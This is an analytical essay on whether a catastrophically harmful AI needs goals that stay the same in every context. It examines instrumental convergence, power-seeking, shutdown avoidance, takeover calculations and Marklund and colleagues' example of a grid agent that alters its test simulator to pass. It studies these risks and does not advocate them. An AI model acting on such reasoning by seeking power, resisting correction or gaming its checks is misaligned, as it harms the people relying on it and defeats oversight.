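# Must a Catastrophically Harmful AI Want the Same Thing in Every Context?

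## What it means for an objective to stay the same across contexts

Many arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe begin with an imagined agent whose goal never changes. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible and is capable enough to turn the planet into them. Theorists describe such an agent with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. People are not much like this, and current AI systems don't seem to be either, since they take on different aims in different conversations. That difference is reassuring if the danger depends on the goal never changing. But if the unchanging goal is only a simplification used for teaching, an AI whose goals come and go could do just as much harm.

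In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei disputes the usual argument that AI must destroy humanity, though he thinks it could. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. As he summarises the argument, developers train a model on many tasks, gaining power helps with nearly all of them, and so the model comes to seek power in the real world as well. He replies that this rests on a hidden assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it "in a clean, consequentialist manner". He writes that Anthropic's own research suggests models are messier than this. They pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the human writing they first learn from, and later training mostly selects among these "personas" instead of installing a new goal.

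Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, rejected the description. "The number of things It wants bears zero relevance to anything," he wrote in an answer that his institute, MIRI, circulated and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that theorists talk about a superintelligence that wants one thing because the math is easier to explain, and that one wanting a hundred things would behave the same way.

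A third position accepts this answer as correct but holds that it misses the important property, which is whether an agent keeps wanting the same things, however many things it wants. An agent might want X in one situation and Y in another and still be highly intelligent in both. Proponents add that training rarely produces fixed goals, and they conclude that nobody can confidently predict what a superintelligence would do over the long run.

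### Three meanings of "monomaniacal"

The three parties use one word for three properties: wanting only one thing, pursuing a goal single-mindedly, and wanting the same things in every context. A person can have one of these properties and lack another. A man who cares only about stamps, but buys them only when he happens to pass the shop, wants one thing but does not pursue it single-mindedly. A mercenary general who fights with total dedication for whichever king is paying him is single-minded, but his objective changes with his employer. Most parents want dozens of things for their children and keep wanting them for decades.

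Amodei's sentence conflates how many goals an agent has with how it pursues them. "Single" and "narrow" describe what the agent wants, while "consequentialist" describes how it acts. A consequentialist agent picks actions by their expected outcomes, and when one route to an outcome closes, it looks for another. Yudkowsky's answer deals only with the number of goals. thezvi also discusses how they are pursued, and denies that the danger requires consequentialism. He writes that an agent with a system of virtue ethics would conclude that growing more powerful is good, and so would one that follows moral rules, within the limits those rules set. He also expects the psychological complexity that Amodei describes to disappear as AI systems improve, since he regards it as a way of coping with limitations. Amodei's observations about present models neither confirm nor refute this prediction.

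Neither of these replies quite addresses whether an AI's objective must stay the same across contexts. The closest is thezvi's remark that power is especially useful to an agent unsure what its ultimate goal will be, which suggests that an agent whose goals change might want power just as much.

Having constant wants is different from thinking in a consequentialist way, though some who hold the third position conflate the two. An agent can reason skillfully about how to get whatever it wants at the moment, and want something else next week. Showing that an AI's wants vary with its situation therefore does not settle how ruthlessly it pursues each of them while it has them.

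### Utility functions with and without a context

Let $o$ stand for an outcome, meaning a full description of how the future goes, including when each event happens. An ordinary utility function $u(o)$ takes an outcome and returns a number. Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* gives the example of an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. A future with 1,000 paperclips that each last 10 seconds scores 10,000. A future with 100 paperclips that each last 200 seconds scores 20,000, so the agent prefers it. This preference is the same every day, before and after a conversation with its makers, and under any instructions.

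A context-dependent utility function $u(o, c)$ takes a second input, the context $c$, which covers anything that can change what the agent wants: its prompt, its observations, its memory, the time, the state of the world. Suppose a factory machine cares about paperclips while a lamp on the wall is green and about staples while the lamp is red. Take two ways the coming year might end, one with a warehouse full of paperclips ($P$) and one with a warehouse full of staples ($S$). The machine's scores could be

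$$u(P, \text{green}) = 1, \quad u(S, \text{green}) = 0, \quad u(P, \text{red}) = 0, \quad u(S, \text{red}) = 1.$$

The two warehouses are the same in both cases. Only the lamp has changed, and the machine's preference between them has reversed.

An objective is context-invariant if the agent ranks outcomes in the same order in every context. The numbers themselves may move, because doubling every score, or adding ten to every score, alters no choice. If the agent also has to choose between gambles, the order alone is too little, and invariance requires that the scores in any two contexts differ only by this kind of stretching and shifting:

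$$u(o, c) = a(c)\,u(o) + b(c), \quad \text{with } a(c) > 0.$$

An agent's objective can stay the same while its behaviour varies. A strong chess program protects a pawn in one position and sacrifices it in another. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia article on AI alignment, uses this example to explain that the program doesn't value pawns for their own sake. In every position it plays the move most likely to lead to checkmate, which usually means keeping its pawns. We therefore can't tell whether an AI's objective changed from seeing it write a poem in the morning and debug a program in the afternoon.

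### Why every agent can seem to have one fixed goal

Any agent can be made to fit this definition by rewriting its objective. If its objective is a context-dependent function $u(o, c)$, one can define a new function $v$ over pairs of context and outcome, so that $v(c, o) = u(o, c)$, and this single function never changes. The factory machine then has one fixed objective, which is paperclips-when-green and staples-when-red. One can even give the complete history of what an agent does a score of 1 and every other history a score of 0, and declare that the agent was maximising this function from the start.

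The distinction between objectives that stay the same across contexts and those that change holds only if we separate what belongs to the outcome from what belongs to the context. Suppose someone likes tea in the morning and wine at night. Their preference depends on the hour, but it is stable, because they will choose tea for the next morning and wine for the next evening whether someone asks them at breakfast or late at night. The hour at which they drink is part of the outcome, while the hour at which someone asks is part of the context and does not change their answer.

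In the morning, a second drinker wants tea both now and on every future occasion, including evenings, but at night it wants wine on every future occasion, including breakfast. The table shows how both drinkers score what they might drink tomorrow. The steady drinker gives one point for tea at breakfast and one for wine in the evening. The shifting drinker gives one point for each serving of whichever drink it currently favours.

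| Tomorrow's drinks | Steady drinker, asked this morning or tonight | Shifting drinker, asked this morning | Shifting drinker, asked tonight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, then tea | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Tea, then wine | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Wine, then tea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wine, then wine | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Only the shifting drinker has a context-dependent objective in the sense under dispute. It ranks a set of future outcomes one way now and will rank the same set differently later. For example, it has a reason to pour away the wine this morning, though it will regret doing so tonight.

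The rewriting trick still produces a fixed function $v$ for the shifting drinker, but $v$ does not describe anything the drinker is trying to bring about. Adding 100 to every morning score would not change the drinker's choices, because in the morning it compares morning scores only with one another. By contrast, an agent whose goal was to reach the pair of context and outcome with the highest $v$ would then do whatever it could to stay in the morning, such as flying west. The same function therefore fits both an agent that uses the scores for whichever context it is in and an agent that also tries to control the context.

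Defenders of the classic argument can't show that it covers every agent just by constructing a fixed utility function for each one, because that function may give the agent no reason to gather resources or protect its goals. Their critics would also be wrong to say that a utility function which depends on time never gives an agent a reason to preserve itself. That may be true of the shifting drinker, but the steady drinker would object to a drug that made tea taste better than wine in the evening, because this drinker already cares about tonight's pleasure.

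We can test whether an agent's objective stays the same across contexts by describing possible futures completely and checking whether the agent's ranking of them changes when only its situation does. New information can change an agent's plans without changing its objective. An agent that reads the weather forecast may cancel a picnic because it now expects rain, but it still ranks sunny picnics against wet ones as it did before.

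### From shared means to catastrophe

*The Superintelligent Will* (2012), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, is the standard statement of the argument that an AI's goals could lead to disaster. It proposes two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help them reach their final goals. A summary of Bostrom's later book, published by the technology think tank IEET, says that if something is likely to raise an agent's chances of reaching its final goals, whatever they are, across a wide range of environments, then it is likely to be a sub-goal of all agents. The philosopher J. Dmitri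 Gallow lists the usual candidates as self-preservation, desire preservation, self-improvement and resource acquisition.

Arbital gives a half-formal version. Take a large collection of utility functions $U_k$, for instance all the workable ones that a short computer program could express. For each, find the best policy $\pi_k$, a policy being a complete plan of what to do in every situation that might arise:

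$$\pi_k = \underset{\pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}[\,U_k \mid \pi\,]$$

$\pi_k$ is the policy with the highest expected score according to $U_k$. If at least 90 per cent of these best policies share some feature, such as gathering matter and energy, then that feature is a convergent strategy. The article says that the 90 per cent threshold is arbitrary. Even an agent that wanted only to keep one button pressed for as long as possible would build a fortress around the button and store energy to repair it. The claim describes what happens by default, and there are exceptions. For example, an agent whose goal is to make paperclips without superconductors will not build superconducting cables. The claim also doesn't require agents to have a built-in drive for resources, just as people buy plane tickets because they want to get somewhere, not because they have a drive to buy tickets.

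Getting from here to catastrophe requires a further step. Gallow quotes Bostrom's 2014 claim that "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe". The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Somebody builds an AI able to carry out large plans that humans cannot stop.
2. Its final goal is something other than human flourishing, as the orthogonality thesis allows.
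3. For most such goals, the AI does better with more resources and without human interference.
4. It therefore has a reason to take resources that humans need, and to prevent humans from switching it off or changing it.
5. It keeps acting on that reason for as long as the plan takes.
6. Humanity permanently loses control of its future, and probably its life.

The fourth step requires more than resources being useful, since an AI might get them by trade. Arbital argues that if an unopposed superintelligence could make $10^{55}$ paperclips by absorbing all the matter within reach, it would respect human property only if it expected to make even more paperclips that way, and it is hard to see how it could.

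A lasting goal seems to enter at the fifth step. Arbital's formula uses the same $U_k$ to choose the policy and to score the final outcome, and everything the agent does happens in between. Suppose the plan is to earn money in the first year, buy factories in the second and make paperclips in the third. If the agent's ranking of outcomes changes after the first year, the formula gives us no reason to expect it to buy the factories. The agent may now value the money for its own sake and be content to stop, or it may want something that leads it to undo its own work. Defenders of the third position have such cases in mind when they say that convergence arguments do not apply to agents with changing goals.

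Bostrom's side can reply that an agent that wants paperclips now can foresee that there will be fewer paperclips if it stops wanting them. It therefore has a reason now to make sure it goes on wanting them, which is why desire preservation appears on Gallow's list. If that works, the argument need not assume constancy, only that the AI cares about the long-term future at some moment and can protect what it cares about. But there are exceptions. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, point out that when other agents can partly see what an artificial general intelligence wants, it might have instrumental reasons to change its utility function, for example to make its promises and threats more believable or to resist blackmail.

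The interruption story also leaves out the possibility that, after the first year, the agent in the example acquires a new goal for which money is just as useful. If gathering resources helps with most goals, then an agent whose goals keep changing may keep gathering resources, even though it has no single goal throughout. Amodei's summary of the pessimistic case allows for something like this. He writes that a model might develop an inherent tendency to seek power, or a tendency to reason about *each task* in a way that predictably leads it to seek power as a means. The second possibility requires the model to keep the same habit of reasoning across tasks, but not the same final goal.

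### Enough for catastrophe, or required for it

The claim that an invariant goal is enough for catastrophe differs from the claim that catastrophe requires one, and evidence against one claim may not count against the other. The classic argument supports only the first claim, and only with further premises, such as that the AI is very capable and that its goal conflicts with human survival. An AI that always wanted to leave the world alone would hurt nobody, and neither would a very weak AI that always wanted paperclips. Showing that real AI systems lack invariant goals would therefore remove a premise of the classic argument, but it would not show that the systems are safe, because they might cause a catastrophe in some other way. Anyone who infers safety from changeable goals needs the second claim and has to argue for it separately.

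Amodei rejects the picture of the monomaniacal AI and offers what he calls a more moderate version of the pessimistic position, for which "we don't need a specific narrow story". He argues that models show many strange behaviours for many reasons. Some of these will be coherent and persistent, some will be destructive, and behaviour that is all three could be fatal in a capable system that is hard to control. An AI might absorb the idea of rebellion from science fiction, decide that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals, or conclude that it is in a video game which it wins by eliminating the other players. thezvi thinks this version is far too mild, but agrees that the danger does not require one narrow goal.

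Amodei still asks for persistence, and the dispute that remains is over how much of it a catastrophe requires. Invariance across every possible context is a very strong condition, and few plans need it. A harmful objective that lasted only six months would be enough for a plan that took no longer than that. Under a weaker condition, the AI's rankings differ between contexts but all favour the same dangerous means. The weakest condition is a single bad context, which would be enough if the AI could do irreversible damage in an afternoon.

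One convincing example of an agent causing a catastrophe with a context-dependent objective would refute the claim that an invariant goal is required. Accidents should not count, since almost any powerful machine could destroy the world by accident. This report uses "catastrophic optimisation" to mean competent pursuit of an objective that ends in permanent harm on a very large scale, and a counterexample has to show why agents with context-dependent objectives would tend to cause such harm in this way.

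## An agent with fixed goals, whether one or a hundred

An agent can want many things and still rank outcomes the same way in every context. Yudkowsky's remark that it makes no difference how many things the agent wants is nearly right, and simple arithmetic shows where it holds and what it leaves out.

### Paperclips, staples and people

Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources and can turn each unit into one paperclip or one staple. It makes $p$ paperclips and $s$ staples, and its utility function is

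$$u = 2p + 3s.$$

A unit spent on staples always earns 3 points and a unit spent on paperclips always earns 2, so the agent makes 100 staples and no paperclips. Although it has two goals, it behaves as it would if staples were its only goal.

The agent diversifies if each further item matters less to it than the one before. Logarithms have this property:

$$u = 2\ln(1+p) + 3\ln(1+s).$$

The next paperclip is now worth about $2/(1+p)$ points and the next staple about $3/(1+s)$. The agent does best when these are equal, since otherwise it could gain by moving resources from one product to the other. It therefore makes about 39.8 paperclips and 60.2 staples. Both agents use all 100 units, so a person who needed some of the metal for a bicycle gets none from either, even though this split looks more moderate.

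If we add a term $4\ln(1+h)$, where $h$ is the number of units the agent spends on human welfare, paperclips get 21.9 units, staples 33.3 and people 44.8. People get a share because the agent now values their welfare, not because it has more goals. If the third term had been for thumbtacks instead, people would still have got nothing.

The weight of each item matters too. If the 4 in front of human welfare were 0.04, the first unit spent on people would bring at most 0.04 points, while the last staple still brings 0.049, so the agent would spend nothing on people even though they are on its list. With a million units, the same agent would spend about 7,900 of them on people, because it would have so many staples that another one would be worth almost nothing. But if it valued every staple at a flat 3 points, it would never spend anything on people, however many units it had.

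How an agent uses its resources can therefore change drastically as it gets more of them, even though its objective stays the same. With 100 units, an agent with utility $u = 100\ln(1+p) + s$ makes 99 paperclips and one staple, and an observer would think it cared only about paperclips. With a million units, it still makes 99 paperclips and uses the other 999,901 units to make staples.

### Goals that an agent can satisfy completely

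An agent whose goal has an end point still might not leave the remaining resources alone, because it may never be certain of success. Suppose an agent scores a future 1 if at least one paperclip exists at the end of the year, and 0 otherwise. Each paperclip has an independent 10 per cent chance of getting lost. Making one paperclip gives the agent a 90 per cent chance of success, making two gives 99 per cent and making three gives 99.9 per cent. No number of paperclips makes success certain, so a strict maximiser always has a reason to make one more.

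That reason to keep making paperclips soon becomes tiny. The seventh paperclip adds less than a millionth of a point, so if the agent loses a millionth of a point for the effort of making each one, it stops at six. Uncertainty about whether it has succeeded makes an agent continue endlessly only if it loses nothing by continuing.

Humans pose a different kind of risk, because making more paperclips does not help if humans might melt them all down. If there is a 1 per cent chance of that, removing it is worth about 0.01 points, ten thousand times the points the agent loses by making one paperclip. An agent with a very modest goal can still have a reason to control anyone who might interfere with it, unless it cares about those people or expects the attempt to fail.

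A designer could instead build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough. *Can we just make it lazy?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this would not make a superintelligence safe. It reasons that a lazy person who could easily create a harder-working mind would hand the work over to it, and that a lazy AI might do the same. This argument shows that a satisficer has no objection to building a dangerous maximiser, but not that it would build one, which depends on whether some easier plan is already good enough.

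*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that refusing wants that are easy to satisfy needlessly turns a cooperative AI into an adversary. It says developers should therefore consider granting such wants as long as they don't catch the AI behaving dangerously. An AI that wanted approval for its behaviour, for example, would be easy to please. But the essay also warns that AIs with such wants would still be at high risk of taking control once they were vastly more powerful than humanity. One reason, suggested by the melted paperclips, may be that such an AI could take control easily and would then no longer depend on humans to satisfy its wants.

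In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes instead that developers train AI systems to be very risk averse, pay them for their work and create institutions through which humans can make credible contracts with them. An AI might have to choose between 100 units of pay and a takeover attempt with a 1 per cent chance of winning it a trillion units. An AI that values every unit equally makes the attempt, because its expected gain is ten billion units. An AI with utility $\ln(1+x)$ for $x$ units takes the pay, which gives it a utility of 4.6, against an expected 0.28 from the attempt. Both AIs want only more units. However, the cautious one also rebels once its chance of success exceeds about 17 per cent, so this amount of risk aversion protects people only while they can keep its chance below that level.

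### Would an agent with several goals rob a bank?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects that showing power would help an AI reach its goals doesn't show that the AI would seek power. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. He also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and he won't throw these aside for a large gain. The argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that an AI would seek so much power that humanity permanently lost control.

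Thorstad is right about this gap. He refrains from robbing banks because some of his goals concern the people he would rob, and because he gives those goals enough weight. In the arithmetic above, he is the agent with a large term for human welfare. Having several goals would not be enough to stop him, since a thief who loves wine, paintings and fast cars also has several, and money helps with all of them.

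He accepts that the weights matter, but asks why anyone should expect them to be bad enough to cause a catastrophe. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. He describes two worse possibilities. In what he calls catastrophic underweighting, an AI cares far too little about whether humans lose control. In rapid swamping, an AI values some other goal so much that an achievable amount of that goal outweighs the loss of human control.

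Suppose an agent gives 1,000 points to any future in which humans stay in control, and 3 points to each staple. If it can make only 100 staples, a takeover gains it at most 300 points, so it leaves people alone. If it could make a million, a takeover could gain it 3 million points, far more than the 1,000 it would lose. But if it scores $s$ staples as $3\ln(1+s)$, even $10^{55}$ of them, Arbital's figure for all the matter within reach, are worth only about 380 points, so it would never take over to make staples. Whether swamping happens therefore depends on the shape of the utility function as well as its weights.

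Thorstad doubts that training will produce such extreme weights. He argues that the famous examples of misplaced goals come from simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests, while language models understand morality well. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model recognises the conflict, but it is weak evidence about how a more powerful successor would weigh that conflict when it had much to gain, because an AI that cared very little about people could give the same answer.

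Other writers think that even a little concern for humans might save us. A contributor to the online discussion *But why would the AI kill us?* estimates that a moderately advanced civilisation could make serious trouble from humans very unlikely using less than a trillionth of its resources. If so, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide whether we survive. The agent that gave human welfare a weight of 0.04 behaves this way once it has a million units to allocate.

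*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on Yudkowsky and Soares's If Anyone Builds It website, disputes the premise. It argues that an AI with some humanlike values doesn't necessarily have all human values at a low weight. The AI might care about people getting what they want, but take that to mean granting every wish, even somebody's wish for the end of humanity. Or it might want to preserve humans, but only after editing them to suit its other tastes. These examples don't establish how likely such distortions are, but they show that the arithmetic assumed $h$ was human welfare as humans understand it. If $h$ instead counted how many people report being content, the agent would spend its 44.8 units on getting those reports.

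### How much a designer would have to specify

A designer has to give the machine the right $h$. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that if the objective is fixed in advance and the agent is capable enough, doing so takes more information than any designer could supply.

In their model, an outcome $o$ is a full record of what happens, and a policy is again a complete plan. The environment determines how likely each outcome is under each policy. The designer's real preferences form a true reward function $r^*$, which gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. Nobody can write $r^*$ down exactly, so the agent gets a proxy reward $\hat r$ instead. The proxy might count passed software tests, come from a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of outcomes, or combine many such measures. The agent then learns how the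 environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues use "consequentialist" to describe objectives rather than how agents reason. An objective is consequentialist if it scores only the outcome, not how the agent produced it.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that a power company uses to maintain its energy grid's software. The agent's proxy reward depends on reducing outages and on writing code that passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages happen because the grid shuts down parts of itself when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. It scores very well on both measures, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. An incompetent agent would have been safer, since the company would probably have rejected its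 code. The company can forbid this trick once it knows about it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many tricks to list in advance.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe relative to two values of expected true reward. The contemporary value $V_0$ is the expected true reward of the best policy anyone could choose while knowing nothing about the environment or the designer's preferences. For the power company, this is the value of running the grid as people run it now. The primordial value $\bar V$ is the best expected true reward from having a highly capable agent pursue a reward function that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent robot maximising a random function of its camera images might rearrange the whole world. They therefore expect $\bar V$ to be far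 below $V_0$. They place a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two and call any performance below it catastrophic.

This definition is broader than catastrophic optimisation. If the designer cares only about one company's software, ruining that software counts as a catastrophe. The theorem implies permanent harm to humanity only when the agent can reach such outcomes and the threshold excludes them.

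### The proof in a world of coloured outcomes

Marklund and colleagues explain their main theorem with a toy problem, restated here with colours for clarity. There is an endless list of outcomes. Each has a 1 per cent chance of being safe, independently of the others, and is randomly assigned one of a million colours. After the designer has written the proxy, a random draw picks one colour, and the agent can bring about only outcomes of that colour. It chooses the available outcome with the highest proxy reward.

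The designer doesn't know which of the million colours will come up, so the proxy has to contain a good choice for each of them. A designer who puts no information into the proxy gets a safe outcome 1 per cent of the time. To get a safe outcome half the time, the designer has to raise the average success rate across all the colours to 50 per cent. Because each outcome's safety is independent, knowing which red outcomes are safe doesn't help with the blue ones, so the information needed for each colour adds up.

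A standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives the minimum information needed for each colour. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question, and raising the chance of a safe choice from 1 to 50 per cent takes at least

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.33 \text{ bits}.$$

The designer can't use fewer bits by perfecting half of the plan and neglecting the rest, because making half of the colours certain to be safe would take about 3.3 bits per colour on average. The whole plan therefore needs at least 2.33 million bits.

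Random behaviour can still be fairly safe in this model, because safe policies can be much more common than safe outcomes. Similarly, most of what an untrained system might do in real life has little effect. If 90 per cent of policies lead to safe outcomes, an agent that picks a policy blindly is usually harmless. An agent that searches for the outcome with the highest proxy reward lacks this protection.

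Theorem 1 states the general result. If the agent's expected true reward is at least $V^\dagger$, then

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\right).$$

The left side is the number of bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward, and the designer's message must be at least that long. On the right, $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent aiming for outcome $o$ could achieve it. The formula uses the most attainable outcome. The last factor is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between the threshold and a baseline made up of the primordial value and half of $\bar\sigma$, the standard deviation of the true reward the agent gets when it maximises the unrelated reward function. With a threshold of 0.5, a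 baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the bound is the same 2.33 million bits.

The number of goals doesn't appear in the formula. If a designer lists a hundred goals and gives each a 32-bit weight, the weights together contain at most 3,200 bits of information. The definitions of the goals may contain more, but a longer list helps only by giving the agent more information about what people want.

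### How strong the bound is

A message of 2.33 million bits takes up about 290 kilobytes, roughly the text of a short novel. A person's choice between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.33 million such choices. That would be expensive but possible. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive amount by suggesting that one outcome might take terabytes to describe, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

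But their formula depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long an outcome's description is. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, picking out a safe one takes less than 7 bits, however many terabytes of logs each outcome contains. It would take a whole terabyte only if about one outcome in $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ were safe. Safe outcomes could be that rare if every random string of sensor readings counts as an outcome, since almost none of them would describe a working grid. But then a short instruction to keep the readings looking like those of an ordinary day would exclude nearly all the bad outcomes.

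Theorem 1 rules out such shortcuts by assuming that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. An agent that learns a blackout in Leeds is bad therefore learns nothing about a blackout in York. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same true reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The bound has the same form but depends on how attainable the groups are. They argue that the bound may stay just as large, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case they consider, the agent can achieve either every outcome in a group or none.

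This is the weakest step in the argument. An agent could easily produce some log of an ordinary day on the grid tomorrow, even though it could hardly produce one exact log on purpose. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The agent then has a 63 per cent chance of being able to reach at least one of them. If no group is more attainable than that, the bound falls from 2.33 million bits to less than four.

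The bound gives only the minimum information the designer needs, so a small bound does not make the proxy safe. The designer also has to know where one group ends and another begins. For example, "few outages and all tests passed" seems to describe a single group, but it includes both a well-run grid and a grid with a doctored simulator.

The theorem also assumes that the designer writes the proxy without knowing anything about the environment beyond what can be inferred from the true preferences, and that those preferences are unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. Neither assumption holds for a power company. Its engineers know a lot about what can happen on the grid, and if that knowledge reduced the million colours to a thousand, the bound would drop to 2,330 bits. People's preferences also depend on the world they live in. However, the engineers know least about the outcomes the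 paper warns about, which only a much more capable agent could find.

The theorem is best read as explaining how competence can make a flawed objective worse. The claim that no designer could supply enough information rests on figures the paper doesn't establish.

### Limiting the agent, or continuing to teach it

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law. It concerns an agent that pursues the proxy only moderately hard. The agent chooses a lottery $P$ over policies, which maximises

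$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r] - d_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0).$$

Here $P_0$ picks at random among the best policies that anyone could choose without information. The second term penalises the agent for moving away from $P_0$, and a larger $\lambda$ makes it pursue the proxy harder. By the theorem, some proxy and some positive $\lambda$ give an expected true reward above $V_0$, however few bits the designer can send. This requires only that some of the policies in $P_0$ sometimes turn out better than others.

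If two policies look equally good beforehand, but one is worth 0.6 and the other 0.4, choosing between them at random gives 0.5 on average. If the proxy scores both correctly and $\lambda = 1$, the agent picks the better one about 55 per cent of the time and averages 0.51. The proxy in the proof is much noisier, but its errors have no consistent direction, so a slight preference for policies it scores higher helps on average.

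Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to an earlier version of itself during training, or stop training early. But the theorem doesn't give a safe value of $\lambda$, and the gain may be tiny. Developers also give up much of what they wanted from a more capable system.

Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest that the agent should keep learning what people want while it works. The designer could correct it after seeing what it does, and the agent could ask when unsure and learn people's preferences from its surroundings. In the world of colours, the designer could then wait for the draw. Choosing well among outcomes of a single colour needs only 2.33 bits by the same measure, compared with 2.33 million for a plan that covers every colour. The proxy now depends on the environment, so Theorem 1 no longer applies.

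This helps only if the corrections arrive before the damage is permanent and the agent accepts them. The power company's engineers can restore the safety limits if they notice the change before the blackout. An agent that cares only about its current proxy has a reason to stop them, just as a paperclip maximiser has a reason to keep its goal of making paperclips. An agent that has always wanted whatever its designers truly prefer would welcome the correction as new information, and its objective would stay the same. Marklund and colleagues leave open when continued learning would prevent a catastrophe.

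They also point out that developers often train a system, freeze it and then deploy it, so it no longer explicitly optimises any reward. Their theorem doesn't establish whether such a system still behaves as if it were pursuing one.

The theorem also derives only what follows from having a fixed objective, not that a catastrophe requires one. The objective doesn't have to stay fixed for long, because the proof requires the proxy to stay the same only while the agent chooses and carries out one policy. If the power company gave its agent an unrelated new proxy every Monday, without using what it had learned the week before, the theorem could apply to each week separately, covering whatever the agent could bring about by Sunday.

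## Agents whose goals are drawn at random

Nobody knows what an advanced AI will want, so some theorists ask what it would do if its goal were drawn at random. If most possible goals would lead the AI to the same action, we can predict that action without knowing its goal. But in the main studies of this kind, the goal is drawn once and the agent keeps it, so the results may not hold for agents whose goals change.

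### Why most goals favour avoiding shutdown

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use a standard model called a Markov decision process. The world has a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which takes it to another state, sometimes with an element of luck. A reward function $R$ gives every state a number, and the agent acts so as to maximise

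$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots\right].$$

Here $s_t$ is the state after $t$ steps, and the discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience. Using the same $R$ at every step amounts to assuming that the goal lasts.

If the context were part of the state, the formula would describe an agent with a reason to control its context, as the rewritten function $v$ does for the shifting drinker. This change would therefore not extend the theorems to an agent with changing goals.

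Turner and colleagues illustrate their results with a small map. From its starting point, the agent can enter a room on the left, a room on the right, or a shutdown state, and it can never come back. The room on the right has two places where the agent can stay forever. The room on the left has one such place and another that the agent has to leave after each visit. Shutdown is therefore only one of the four places where the agent can stay forever.

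Turner and colleagues define what "most" goals favour by taking any reward function and listing every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. Suppose a very patient agent does best by shutting down under one of these versions. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a place in the right-hand room gives another version, under which the agent does better by settling in that room than by shutting down. Every version that favours shutdown has such a partner, so avoiding shutdown is at least as good as choosing it in at least half of the versions.

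In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raise this to at least three-quarters for the same map. One explanation is that the swap works with each of the other three places, so every version that favours shutdown has three partners. Turner and Tadepalli add that in the video game Pac-Man, where a living player can reach a vast number of situations, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

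Turner and colleagues also define the power that a state gives an agent, as the average over possible goals of how well the agent could do from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total reward the agent can expect from state $s$ if its reward function is $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction turns the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2. A place in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, which is the average value of the higher of two such rewards. This definition again uses the same $R$ both to choose the agent's later actions and to score them, so it measures how well an agent can pursue a goal it still has.

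A move that gives more power isn't always the best move for more goals. In another of their examples, going north keeps three final states within reach, while going north-east keeps only two of those three. North gives more power (3/4 versus 2/3), but it is the best move for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for the rest.

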